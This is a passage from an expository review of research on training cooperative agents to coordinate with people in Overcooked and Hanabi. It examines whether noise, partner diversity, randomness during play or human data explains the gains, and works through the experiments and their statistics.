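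But an agent could learn those expectations without human data, because practice with any erratic partner would teach it not to count on perfect help. The planner had no such practice, so its failure is evidence only against the version of the noise explanation in which unfamiliar situations are the whole problem. Noise could still explain the benefit if a noisy partner also teaches the agent to rely less on what its partner does.

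A second planner used a model of its partner. It did well when Carroll and colleagues gave it the proxy itself as the model, but much worse when they gave it the training clone and tested it with the proxy. In that second test, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or no reward. The training clone was a model of human play, but it was not accurate enough to help this planner.

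The agents got stuck in loops because they were all deterministic. Carroll and colleagues made them so because planning around a random partner takes too much computation, and even the clones always took their most probable action. If a deterministic pair returns to an earlier situation and both agents choose as they did before, they will repeat the same moves until the game ends. A single random step might have freed them. Because the experiment removed the noise from both the human model and the test partner, the agents' failure cannot show whether the human-aware agent benefited from human-like behaviour or from noise. The experiment also covered only two kitchens, in games of 100 steps.

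### Does a better prediction of people mean a more human model?

Carroll and colleagues also measured how well each policy predicted the actions of the people in the study. The clones predicted them fairly well, and the self-play and population agents predicted them poorly. In their explanation, an agent trained with copies of itself in effect treats a human partner as another copy, which is a bad model of a person, while an agent trained with a clone has a much better model.

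Carroll and colleagues used cross-entropy, which is the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the policy gave to the action the person took. This measure penalises confident mistakes heavily. A policy that gives each of six possible actions equal probability has a loss of log 6, or about 1.8, while one that gives the person's action a probability of 0.001 has a loss of about 6.9. They set 0.001 as the lowest probability in the calculation, which helped the self-play and population agents most because those agents were most often confident and wrong.

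A policy could therefore improve its score by becoming less certain, without learning anything about people. Some of the clones' advantage may have come from this. The paper's appendix also reports prediction accuracy, which penalises confident mistakes less, but the paper reports neither measure for a self-play agent with added noise. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the clones' advantage came from their resemblance to people.

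### The missing control

The clone also differed from a self-play partner in that it did not learn, which is a separate matter from noise or human habits. Two agents that learn together can drift towards a convention because each adjusts to the other, whereas an agent training with a fixed partner has to fit in with what that partner already does.

| Training partner | As random as the clone? | Human-like? | Learns alongside the agent? |
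|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the agent | probably less random | no | yes |
| Population of three | unknown | no | yes |
| Cloned human | yes | roughly | no |
| Missing control | yes | no | no |

The control would be a fixed partner that is exactly as random as the clone but does not resemble people. One way to build it is to take the clone's six action probabilities in each situation and reassign them according to a trained self-play agent's ranking of the actions. The largest probability would go to the highest-ranked action, the next largest to the second, and so on. The partner would have the same entropy as the clone in every situation, but its errors would not come from human data.

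If an agent trained with this partner did as well with people as the human-aware agent, the clone's resemblance to people would be unnecessary. If it did worse, resemblance would be a strong candidate explanation but not the only one, because partners that are equally random in each situation can lead an agent into very different situations. For example, the clone might fill the bottom pot while the control keeps returning to the top one with an occasional wrong step. The experiment would therefore also have to record which situations each agent met in training.

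One reviewer thanked Carroll and colleagues for running a roughly similar comparison, which tested their method against a "noisy optimality" condition from earlier research. A noisily optimal partner usually picks good actions and makes worse mistakes less often. In the most common version, Boltzmann rationality, the action probabilities follow the same exponential formula as the policy that training with an entropy bonus converges to. The reviewer gives no figures and the published paper omits the experiment, so this comparison cannot replace the missing control.

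Human error is likely to differ from this sort of noise. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) point out that noisily optimal models can predict people well in new environments if people are close to optimal, but fail when people depart from the best action systematically. In Counter Circuit, a player who has not noticed that onions can go over the counter will carry every one of them around it. A noisily optimal partner would pass most of them across and carry a few the long way. An agent trained with that partner would learn to tolerate an occasional detour, but could still spend the game waiting at the counter for a player who never comes.

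Researchers could test whether such habits matter more than the amount of noise by using a program in place of the human partner. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) uses such a program in some of its experiments, with parameters fitted to human data or chosen to produce human-like behaviour. With a similar program, researchers could make the partner more random without changing its habits, or change its habits without changing its randomness, which they could not do with real players.

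Carroll and colleagues' suggestions for future work are compatible with the rival explanation. They propose adding several cloned human models to a training population and say that the clones need not be accurate, as long as together they cover the range of things people might do. If that worked, much of the benefit would come from variety, although the variety would still have to include human behaviour.

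They also say that reinforcement learning might recover most of the lost performance without human data if the agent trained on a wide enough range of situations. Each of their agents learned a single kitchen, but they would like to train one agent to work in arbitrary kitchens, where it might need more general ways of coordinating, perhaps the same ones that people use. Such an agent would meet far more situations and have less use for a convention like "we use the top pot", which means nothing in a kitchen with one pot or with pots side by side. Either change could improve performance, so the experiment could show that human data is unnecessary without showing which change had made up for its absence.

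## Does it help if the agent itself acts at random?

Whoever runs a trained agent can keep its randomness by sampling its actions or remove it by always taking the most probable action, however noisy the training was. The effects of this choice are easiest to see when two cooks get in each other's way.

### Two cooks in a corridor

Two cooks block each other in a corridor two squares wide. At every time step, each cook independently moves aside with probability p. They can pass if exactly one moves. If neither moves, they stay stuck, and if both move, they block each other again on the other side. The chance of clearing the block at any time step is therefore 2p(1 − p).

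At p = 0 the cooks never get past each other. At p = 0.1 they have a 0.18 chance of doing so at each step, so the block lasts about 5.6 steps on average, and at p = 0.5 it lasts 2. Above 0.5 the block lasts longer again, and at p = 1 the cooks sidestep together forever. A little randomness is therefore enough to end a deadlock that two deterministic copies would never escape, like the one that trapped Carroll and colleagues' planners.

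A person will not usually step aside exactly as often as the agent does. If the agent steps aside with probability p and the person with probability q, they clear the block with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) at each step. If the person never moves, this equals p, so the agent should step aside as often as it can. If the person gives way 90 per cent of the time, an agent that always holds its course clears the block with probability 0.9 per step. With p = 0.5, the probability is 0.5 whatever the person does, so the agent will eventually get past a person who never moves, but it will take longer on average than an agent that holds its course when the person usually gives way.

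It also makes mistakes when nobody is in the way. With a 5 per cent chance of a wrong move at each step, an agent completes a 20-step task without error only about 36 per cent of the time. These mistakes matter less in Overcooked, where a cook can undo most wrong moves, than in Hanabi, where nobody can take back a wrongly played card. If each wrong move takes the cook a square backwards, a 20-square trip takes about 22 steps.

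An agent can mostly avoid this problem by acting at random only when it is stuck. The cloned humans in Overcooked had a rule like this. If a person never gives way, an agent that errs 5 per cent of the time needs at least 20 steps on average to get past, even if every error is a step aside. An agent that holds its course for three steps and then steps aside with probability 0.5 at each step needs 5 on average, and makes no random moves when it isn't stuck. But it has to remember how long it has been stuck.

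### When a random policy beats every deterministic one

An agent never needs to act at random if its partner is fixed and nothing is hidden from it. An agent without memory may need to if it cannot tell two situations apart, as Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) proved with a very small example in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*.

Their example works like a pair of identical-looking rooms, each with a left door and a right door. In one room the left door earns a point and leads to the other room, where the right door does the same. The wrong door costs a point and leaves the agent where it was. An agent without memory can't tell the rooms apart, so a deterministic policy must always choose the same door. At best it is right once, moves to the other room, and is wrong from then on, scoring −98 over 100 steps. An agent that tosses a coin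 scores 0 on average. The difference grows in proportion to the points for each door, so the advantage of the random policy can be as large as you like.

Zero is still a poor result, because an agent that could tell the rooms apart would score 100. An agent that alternates between left and right scores at least 98, because only its first choice can be wrong. It only needs to remember which door it tried last. The coin toss is the best policy only for an agent that cannot remember this.

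Singh and colleagues knew this and excluded memory on purpose. Methods that worked out the hidden situation from past observations usually assumed the designer knew how many situations there were, and they could need a lot of data and computation. Williams and Singh call them "notoriously expensive" in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*. Policies without memory can also do fairly well in practice, according to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, although finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

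Overcooked shows both cooks the whole kitchen, but an agent still cannot see what sort of partner it has. The reinforcement-learning agents in the study by Carroll and colleagues chose their actions from the current state of the kitchen, using a network without memory. A person who is about to give way and a person who never will can look identical to such an agent. Suppose that half of all people always step aside in the corridor and half never do:

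| Agent | Steps to pass a person who always steps aside | Steps to pass a person who never does |
|---|---|---|
| Never steps aside | 1 | never passes |
| Always steps aside | never passes | 1 |
| Steps aside with probability 0.5 | 2 on average | 2 on average |
| Holds its course once, then steps aside | 1 | 2 |

Both deterministic agents without memory fail with half the population. The random agent always gets through eventually. The agent with memory, though deterministic, is as fast as the random one with stubborn people and faster with everyone else.

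However, memory does not help two identical agents in mirror-image positions. Both hold their course, then both step aside, and they are stuck again with identical memories. They need either a random choice or a visible difference between them. Random play is therefore more valuable when an agent meets its own copy than when it meets a person, who is unlikely to mirror it for long.

The item a cook is carrying could serve as the visible difference. Carroll and colleagues noticed informally that their human-aware agent did something like this in Coordination Ring. It kept to the shorter path when taking a plate to collect a soup, even if the person was in the way, but when carrying onions it tended to take whichever route the person left open. A person can learn a rule like that, so neither player has to choose a route at random.

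### What people can learn from watching

Some players in the same study learned to keep clear of a self-play agent that always delivered soup by the same route. If the agent had varied its route at random, players would have had less of a pattern to learn.

Randomness also makes it harder to tell what an agent is doing now. Suppose a cook is in the middle of a kitchen, with onions to the left and plates to the right, and an observer thinks both are equally likely to be its goal. If 95 per cent of the cook's steps go towards its goal, a single step left makes onions 19 times as likely as plates. If only 60 per cent do, a step left makes onions 1.5 times as likely, and a step right cancels it. An observer who knows these probabilities would then need about 40 steps on average to become as sure as one step made them in the first case. By that time the cook would be eight squares to the left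 and would probably have reached the onions.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call a robot's movement predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly. When a robot arm reaches for one of two cups that stand close together, the direct path is the predictable one, but for much of the way it could lead to either cup. A path that swings out to one side is less predictable but reveals the goal sooner.

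Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, tested this with 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a robot called HERB or a human arm. Some rated how well each movement matched the one they had imagined. Direct movements scored 0.8 points higher than exaggerated ones on a seven-point scale. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, and were scored on being both right and early. They averaged 6.75 with the exaggerated movements and 5.73 with the direct ones, against 2.5 for guessing at a random time. Both effects were small, and people did not find HERB's direct path more predictable. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, they got five different answers.

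In a second experiment with 297 usable responses, exaggerating the dot's path improved the scores up to a point, after which more exaggeration made no further difference. The researchers then showed 90 people only the first half of the movement. These viewers were more confident and more often right with a moderate exaggeration than with none or an extreme one. Those who saw the extreme version were more inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither object.

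In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people prepare tea orders alongside a real robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Each person saw the robot make direct movements, exaggerated movements, and movements from a standard planner that only had to reach the cup without hitting anything. When the cups were close together, people identified the right one 33 per cent faster with exaggerated movements than with direct ones, and were much slower with the standard planner.

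Total task time fell less, and the difference between exaggerated and direct movements was not statistically significant (p = .27), partly because some people who had guessed the cup early looked back at the robot to check. The standard planner was clearly worse on this measure too.

That planner builds its path from random samples, but the experimenters generated a few paths in advance, chose the least legible one for each cup, and showed everybody the same one. So the result shows that people had trouble with a strange movement, not that they have trouble with random behaviour. Some of them still saw intentions in the movement. One said the robot had tricked them, and another said it seemed to be searching before it chose a cup.

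A deterministic agent can therefore be hard to predict. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), Dragan and Srinivasa tested how much practice helps by showing 25 people videos of a robot called HERB reaching for a bottle in 13 positions. Before and after watching, people had to pick which of three movements the robot would make. Their accuracy rose from 62 to 77 per cent. For a second group, the robot moved its shoulder more and its wrist less than a person would. It was just as consistent, but accuracy rose only from 34 per cent, about chance, to 48 per cent. Showing people 21 or 29 examples instead of 13 did not help.

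An Overcooked agent that plays greedily gives people a fixed habit to learn, but they may not learn it. A simple route to the serving counter is easy to pick up, while a policy that reacts to small details of the kitchen might seem random to a person even if it is deterministic.

### Regular errors and random errors

*Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing randomness itself. Thirty people played a game in which missiles fall towards cities. A software agent helped to aim at the missiles, but only the person could fire, and the person could take over the aiming at any time. Some agents missed in a regular way, for example by always aiming too high and too far right, with random scatter added, while others had only random scatter. The researchers adjusted the agents in pairs, one regular and one random, so that both hit about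 the same share of missiles when playing alone. That share was roughly 70 per cent for the accurate pair and 30 per cent for the inaccurate pair.

People performed better with the more predictable agents, relied on them more, trusted them more and found the work less demanding. A likely reason is that people can correct for an error only when they know its direction. If they know the agent aims too far right, for example, they can move the crosshair left. So when two agents perform equally well alone, the more predictable one can be the better partner.

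The game does not test the main argument for randomness, though, which is that a random move can break a deadlock. No deadlock can arise here, because the agent cannot block the person and the person can always overrule it. In a narrow kitchen, the same regularity could keep two cooks stuck in each other's way.

Unpredictability might also help by keeping people alert. Daronnat and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people and agents took turns, and agents that were up to 30 per cent less accurate could improve joint performance by making people less complacent. In the familiarisation study, Dragan and Srinivasa also asked 16 people to stand as close to the robot as they felt was safe. After watching it move, people stood about seven inches closer than before, and half of them were now too close. The researchers suggest that less predictable motion could sometimes be safer. This is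 a good reason for caution around a heavy robot arm, but it doesn't apply to a cook in a video game.

### Playing one policy both ways

The most direct test would take a single trained policy and pair some people with its greedy version and others with its sampled version. Both versions would have the same training partner, training situations and learned conventions, so any difference in the results would have to come from randomness during play. If the idle cook's problem is that it is too predictable, the sampled version should do better.

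Carroll and colleagues did not compare their agents in this way, and the greedy tests by Forkel and colleagues do not show whether random actions would help a person.

A human proxy would make it easier to compare sampling with greedy play, but it could bias the result in either direction. A proxy cloned from human play never adapts, so it gains nothing from a predictable partner, which favours sampling. But it also moves at random when stuck, which eventually frees a greedy agent too and hides the main advantage of sampling.

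With people, the results could change during a session. The sampled version might do better in the first game, when neither player knows how to get past the other, and the greedy version might catch up as the person learns its routes. An average over all the games could show no difference between the two versions, so the experiment would need to compare early games with late ones and record how long each block lasted.

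Testing a version that plays greedily until it gets stuck, and only then acts at random, would help to explain any advantage of sampling. If it did at least as well as the sampled version, the agent would need randomness only to escape from deadlocks. Comparing kitchens would also help, because the cooks cannot collide in Forced Coordination. If sampling helped as much there as in Coordination Ring, clearing blocked paths could not be the main reason for the advantage.

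## Is a noisier or more varied training partner enough?

A partner's randomness can shape what an agent learns even if the agent always plays greedily. Carroll and colleagues left open whether an equally random partner could have replaced their cloned human model. Since then, researchers have built several kinds of training partner without human data. Some add random moves to a copy of the agent. Others train one agent with a partner population, which is a set of different policies.

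### A partner that moves at random half the time

Yan, Guo and colleagues, in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), tried the simplest kind of noise in Overcooked. In their method, E3T, the partner is a copy of the agent whose policy they mix with a uniform one:

partner's policy = (1 − ε) × agent's policy + ε × uniform policy

At each step the partner makes a random move with probability ε, and otherwise follows a copy of the agent's policy. The partner improves as the agent improves, but the added noise stays the same. With ε = 0.5 and six actions, a partner whose copied policy is certain of the next move makes that move with probability 0.58 and each of the other five with probability 0.08. The entropy of the resulting policy is 1.35, out of a maximum of 1.79.

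Yan and colleagues tried values of ε from 0.1 to 0.9 in four kitchens and from 0 to 0.5 in Forced Coordination. As they added noise, scores in Coordination Ring rose and then fell. The best value was 0.5 with the human proxy and 0.3 with other AI agents. They suggest the proxy often stands still, so working with it takes less coordination. Training with a partner that wastes many of its steps may also prepare an agent for a proxy that does the same.

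In Forced Coordination the best value of ε was zero. If passing an onion to the other cook takes five correct moves in a row, a partner with ε = 0.5 gets all five right about 7 per cent of the time. An agent trained with that partner gets little practice at cooking and serving, which may also have happened when agents trained with Carroll and colleagues' clone.

Across all five kitchens, E3T averaged 114.1 points with the proxy. Ordinary self-play averaged 65.8, and the best population method in the comparison averaged 89.7. E3T took 1.9 hours of training per kitchen, compared with 17.9 for that population method.

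Besides adding noise, E3T trains a network to predict the partner's next move from its last five, and the agent uses this prediction when it chooses its own action. The copy that plays the partner receives random numbers in place of a prediction, which makes it less responsive. Yan and colleagues tested noise and prediction separately. Noise alone did better than self-play in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, and prediction alone did better than self-play in all five. Using both gave the best average.

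The ingredients also affect each other. In Coordination Ring, the network predicted the proxy's next action correctly about 55 per cent of the time after training with noise and about 40 per cent without it, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. A partner that always behaves like the agent gives the network few examples of other behaviour to learn from.

The noise-only version is close to the control that Carroll and colleagues lacked. It trains without a cloned human or a predictor. But its partner learns alongside the agent, so the pair can still drift towards a convention, and nobody matched the partner's randomness to the clone's. Yan and colleagues also did not compare this version with an agent trained with a cloned human. Their experiment shows that adding noise improves on self-play, but not that it works as well as using human data.

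Human data also influenced the choice of final agents. For the human study, Yan and colleagues used the values of ε that had done best with the proxy, and picked individual agents by their scores with it. The proxy is itself a model cloned from human data.

In that study, 20 people each played three one-minute games with each of two agents in each kitchen, for a total of 600 games. They scored more with E3T than with the agent from the best population method, and more of them preferred E3T. Yan and colleagues took the human scores for the other methods from earlier papers. Nobody played with the noise-only agent, so we can't tell how much of E3T's success with people came from the noisy partner rather than the predictor.

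The paper also proves a limit on how much an agent trained for the noisy partner can lose when it plays with the noiseless copy. The limit is too loose to help at these noise levels. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1 per cent, a common setting, the limit exceeds everything the pair could earn once ε passes 0.0025.

### How noise can settle a convention

Yan and colleagues ran a smaller test with a game that ends after one choice, so unfamiliar situations cannot be the explanation. One player picks a row of a 100-by-100 table, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell. Most rows have a single matching column that gives the full point, and a near miss gives a little. Two players could settle on any of 98 such arbitrary pairings. But the first column gives the full point with either of the first two rows.

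A column player whose partner often chooses at random does best by choosing the first column, which succeeds by accident twice as often as any other. Separately trained column players therefore tend to choose the same column, and a row player can match it with either of two rows. Yan and colleagues report that agents from separate runs reached the full score when ε was below 1, but failed when the partner was completely random. In that case the row player had no reason to prefer the first two rows, because every row earns the full point in only one column.

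Yan and colleagues say the noise improves exploration, which may be part of the explanation. The arithmetic also shows that training with a noisy partner can favour one convention over another, but only if mistakes do more harm under one than the other. Noise doesn't help in this way when two robots must choose whether to swerve left or right, because an error does equal harm on either side.

They also tested noise without the predictor in a simulated football game, where three attackers try to score past a keeper and a defender. Teams of players from different self-play runs scored in 7 per cent of attempts. After training with random moves, such teams scored in 49 per cent. Players did about equally well with their own training partners under the two methods, at 79 and 76 per cent. Each method had only three training runs, and the standard error on the 49 per cent was 21 percentage points.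 All three players made random moves during training, so the agent's own noise may also have contributed.

### Disturbing the partner after self-play

In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) added noise only near the end of training their Hanabi agents. They first studied why some agents play well together without having trained together. They trained 30 agents, ten with each of three algorithms, and tested all 900 combinations. For each combination, they measured how often the new partner would have chosen the same action as the agent's training partner in the situations that arose. The correlation between this similarity and the score was between 0.87 and 0.91.

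The correlation does not prove that similarity causes good scores, because misunderstandings between two agents move the game into unusual situations, where their policies may agree less often. Still, it gave Yu and colleagues the idea of making the training partner behave less like its usual self, since they could not make strangers more similar to it.

They trained agents by ordinary self-play for 400 epochs, until learning was close to complete. For another 100 epochs, they replaced 20 per cent of the partner's chosen actions with other legal actions. They tried the worst alternative, the best alternative and a random one. Random replacements worked best, even though a partner that picks its second-best move makes a more believable mistake.

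The table gives average scores out of 25. The comparison agents trained for the full 500 epochs without noise.

| Algorithm | Same algorithm, no noise | Same algorithm, noise | Other algorithms, no noise | Other algorithms, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 13.55 | 15.72 | 12.39 | 13.25 |
| Value decomposition | 7.70 | 11.38 | 9.97 | 12.14 |
| Simplified action decoder | 14.12 | 14.70 | 11.32 | 13.19 |

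All six averages rose, although the gain of 0.58 for the simplified action decoder when paired with agents of the same type is smaller than the standard errors. The noise was added late, so it can help even after a pair has had time to form conventions.

The noise probably did not wipe out the codes. Suppose two agents use a certain hint to mean that the newest card is playable, and each turn offers ten legal moves. When the card is playable, the hint appears 80 per cent of the time. When it is not, the hint appears by accident about 2 per cent of the time. If the card is playable on half of all turns, the hint is right 36 times out of 37. If the hint instead meant something true on one turn in twenty, it would be right only about two times in three. Noise at this level would make codes for rare events unreliable but barely affect codes for common ones.

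This method comes closer than E3T to changing only the noise, and its training used no human data. However, the partner is still a copy that learns with the agent, and Yu and colleagues report results for only one noise level. They also tested the method only with AI partners, not with a human proxy or people.

### Partners at different stages of learning

A noisy copy makes more mistakes than the agent, but it has the same habits. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) wanted partners that differed in both habits and skill. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents in self-play from different random seeds. It saves a copy of each, called a checkpoint, at three points: before training, when the agent earns half its final reward, and at the end. A new agent then trains with these 96 partners, one drawn at random for each game.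 The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them, as Carroll and colleagues' agent did to the clone.

Strouse and colleagues then changed the population to find out what mattered. In some versions they kept only the fully trained agents. In others they varied the partners' neural networks, giving only some of them a memory and making some much narrower. The table shows the average number of soups served per 540-step game.

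| Training partners | With the human proxy | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checkpoints | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| All checkpoints, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Finished agents only, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

The early checkpoints more than doubled the score with the proxy. Varied networks helped only when the population had no early checkpoints. In another test, an agent trained with four seeds and their checkpoints, 12 partners in all, served 8.4 soups with the proxy, so a few partners of different skill were better practice than 32 experts. Adding more seeds helped up to about 32, then the score levelled off.

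If conventions were the main obstacle, training with 32 independently trained experts should have prepared the agent well, unless the experts had all settled on similar conventions. Clumsy partners seem to provide something that experts do not. It could be randomness, since an untrained agent chooses almost evenly among its actions. It could also be slowness, or the half-finished soups and stray plates that a beginner leaves behind. In kitchens where one cook can do the whole job, an untrained partner also forces the agent to learn to do it alone.

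Strouse and colleagues removed the untrained and half-trained checkpoints together, so we can't tell from the experiment which kind the agent needed. If the untrained ones were enough, random noise might work nearly as well. Gessler and colleagues tested the role of unfamiliar situations more directly by changing the states in which training games start.

### What people made of the varied training

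Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with agents from every training method. The order of kitchens and partners was random, and the statistical analysis accounted for differences in skill between players. These choices avoid two weaknesses of Carroll and colleagues' study, which used a fixed order of kitchens and treated each person's games as unrelated.

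Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent served more soups than teams with agents trained through self-play, in a group of 32 learning agents, or alongside a model trained to imitate human play (p < .001 for all three comparisons). People also did much worse with the version trained without early checkpoints.

The result also suggests that Carroll and colleagues' population of three had a weakness besides its small size. A group of 32 that learned together still did worse than a population built from 32 separate runs.

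The cook that had stood idle in Asymmetric Advantages also started working again. Strouse and colleagues measured how unequally each player used the pots in kitchens with two, on a scale from 0 for equal use to 1 for using only one. People scored 0.14 and the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored 0.11, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. An agent can evidently learn to use both pots without human data. It could have learned this from its partners' different conventions, if some of the 32 experts preferred one pot and some the other, or from their mistakes, if beginners left onions in both.

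The scores make the comparison with human data look more one-sided than it is. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen, compared with about 16 in the earlier study, and used half of them to build the clone for training. They compared an agent trained with this one clone to an agent trained with 96 partners. Their result shows that training with varied partners can work better than training with a single rough imitation of people. Like Carroll and colleagues, they suggest training with several clones of human players.

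People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to the clone-trained one, but by a narrow margin (p = .047) that was smaller than the gap in scores. They clearly preferred the clone-trained agent to the one from the group of 32 (p = .003), although they served about as many soups with either. Training with a human model may make an agent more pleasant to work with even when it does not raise the score.

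### Rewarding partners for being different

Fictitious Co-Play relies on random seeds to produce partners with different habits. Trajectory diversity, which Lupu and colleagues proposed in 2021, rewards differences directly. As Yan and colleagues describe it, the method trains a population together with one agent that must work with every member. It adds a reward for the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the members' trajectories, which are the full sequences of situations and actions in their games. This divergence is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each member from the population's average. It is zero if all the members behave alike, even if they all behave randomly.

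Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, reward variety one action at a time. They take the average policy of the population, π̄, which gives each action the mean of the probabilities that the members give it. Each member trains with a copy of itself and receives

reward − α log π̄(a|s)

for taking action a in situation s. The rarer an action is in the population as a whole, the more it earns. If four of five members always go left and the fifth always goes right, going left earns a bonus of 0.22α and going right earns 1.61α. Averaged over the population, the bonus equals α times the entropy of π̄. Because it is part of the reward, members also gain from reaching situations where the population's behaviour is varied, as they would under the maximum-entropy objective.

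Zhao and colleagues trained five members this way and saved a beginner, a middle and a best version of each. The final agent trained with these 15 partners and met the difficult ones more often. The method ranks partners from 1, the easiest for the agent to score with, to 15, the hardest, and chooses each with a probability proportional to the cube of its rank. The hardest partner appears in 23 per cent of games, compared with 7 per cent if all were equally likely. If the five beginners are the hardest to score with, they fill 79 per cent of the training games. Zhao and colleagues found that the agent did worse with the proxy without this scheme, possibly because it had less practice with clumsy partners.

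### Two kinds of variety with the same entropy

The population's entropy combines the randomness of each member with the differences between members. For n members with policies π₁ to πₙ, the average policy is the mean of their probabilities, so

H(π̄) = −Σ π̄(a) log π̄(a) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ πᵢ(a) log π̄(a)

The logarithm of π̄(a) can be written as log πᵢ(a) − log(πᵢ(a)/π̄(a)). Putting this into the sum splits it in two:

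H(π̄) = (1/n) Σᵢ H(πᵢ) + (1/n) Σᵢ KL(πᵢ ‖ π̄)

The first part is the members' average entropy, and the second is their average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the average policy, which is again the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Trajectory diversity rewards only the second part, computed over whole games instead of single actions. Zhao and colleagues' bonus rewards the sum of both parts, so a member can earn it by acting more randomly or differently from the others.

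Three pairs of partners facing a choice between left and right show how much the sum can hide:

| Probability of going left | Average entropy | Divergence | Population entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

All three have an entropy of ln 2, the highest possible for two actions, but an agent would learn different things from them. Suppose the agent has to guess which way its partner will go ten times in a row. With either member of the first pair, it will average five correct guesses whatever it does. With a member of the last pair, an agent with memory can use the first move to predict the rest, so it averages 9.5. An agent without memory cannot tell the two partners apart and averages five.

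The pairs also put the agent in different situations. A partner that goes left or right at random mostly stays near where it started, like the cook in the corridor, while the two steady partners soon reach opposite ends of the kitchen. Even an agent without memory could learn more from the steady pair, because it would see both ends.

Showing which kind of variety helped would require measuring the members' entropies and their divergence separately. A stronger test would train two populations to the same total entropy, one of noisy partners with similar habits and the other of steady partners with different habits. If people worked equally well with agents trained with each population, it would be hard to argue that distinct habits were necessary.

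Zhao and colleagues tried a related measure that does distinguish the two kinds. It adds the members' average entropy to their average pairwise divergence. This gives 0.69 for the first pair in the table and infinity for the last. Agents from populations trained with this measure did worse with the proxy than those from populations trained with the population entropy. However, the measure has no upper limit, and using such a measure as a reward can make training unstable, so this result does not count against distinct habits. Zhao and colleagues had chosen the population entropy partly to avoid that instability.

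### Did the population bonus do what it was for?

Zhao and colleagues also measured the population's entropy with different weights on the bonus, in the version of the paper they published in 2023. These are some of the values:

| Weight α | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
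| 0.005 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.04 |
| 0.01 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.84 | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| 0.04 | 1.19 | 1.35 | 1.12 | 1.46 | 1.79 |

Large weights clearly raised the entropy. But the 2021 version lists the weight in the main experiments as 0.01, or 0.04 in Forced Coordination. At 0.01, the entropy was hardly higher than without a bonus in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, and slightly lower in Coordination Ring. It rose more in Counter Circuit, but a weight of 0.001 produced the same value there, so chance may explain much of the rise.

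Even so, agents trained with the bonus did better with the proxy than agents trained without the bonus. The bonus may have made each member less random and the members more different from one another, leaving the total about the same. It may also have changed the beginner and middle versions, which the table doesn't cover because it describes each population only at the point where it earned its best reward. Luck in the five training runs may also explain part of the benefit.

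The 1.79 in Counter Circuit is the highest entropy possible with six actions. Five members that never acted randomly could reach at most 1.61, by each choosing a different action, so some of the entropy must have come from randomness within the members. They may have been moving at random without having learned to cook. Yan and colleagues also found the weight hard to tune in their one-choice game.

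Zhao and colleagues tested their agent with people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, following Carroll and colleagues' procedure. Averaged over the five kitchens, people scored more with this agent than with agents from trajectory diversity or Fictitious Co-Play, and about as much as pairs of people did. The paper shows these averages in a chart but doesn't give the number of participants. The scores for self-play and the population of three come from the 2019 study, so comparisons with them also involve different participants, recruited at a different time.

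The version of Fictitious Co-Play in this comparison used ten seeds instead of the original 32. Zhao and colleagues had found that ten worked better than five, which suggests that more might have helped further. The network they describe also has no memory, whereas Strouse and colleagues' agents had memory and could use it to tell partners apart. In Yan and colleagues' tests with the proxy, Fictitious Co-Play averaged 71.7 points and self-play 65.8, a difference no larger than the uncertainty, whereas Strouse and colleagues had found a large difference. How well a varied population works evidently depends on details of the training, and a ranking from one paper may not hold in another.

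### Learning more than one response

A varied population is of limited use to an agent that treats all its partners the same way. Yan and colleagues criticise earlier population methods for this, and their predictor is one answer to it. Newer work lets the agent choose between several behaviours. *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) trains a two-level agent with a population of ready-made partners. The upper level uses memory to follow the game and chooses one of several "skills", which the lower level carries out until the agent switches.

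When such an agent trains only on the reward for soup, its skills often become nearly identical, however varied the partners are. Ahmad and colleagues prevent this with an extra reward equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current skill's action probabilities and the average action probabilities over all skills. The average of this reward over skills is the second part of the population-entropy formula, applied to one agent's skills instead of the members of a population. For example, the extra reward is zero if two skills both choose left or right at random, but 0.37 if they go left with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the agent uses them equally often.

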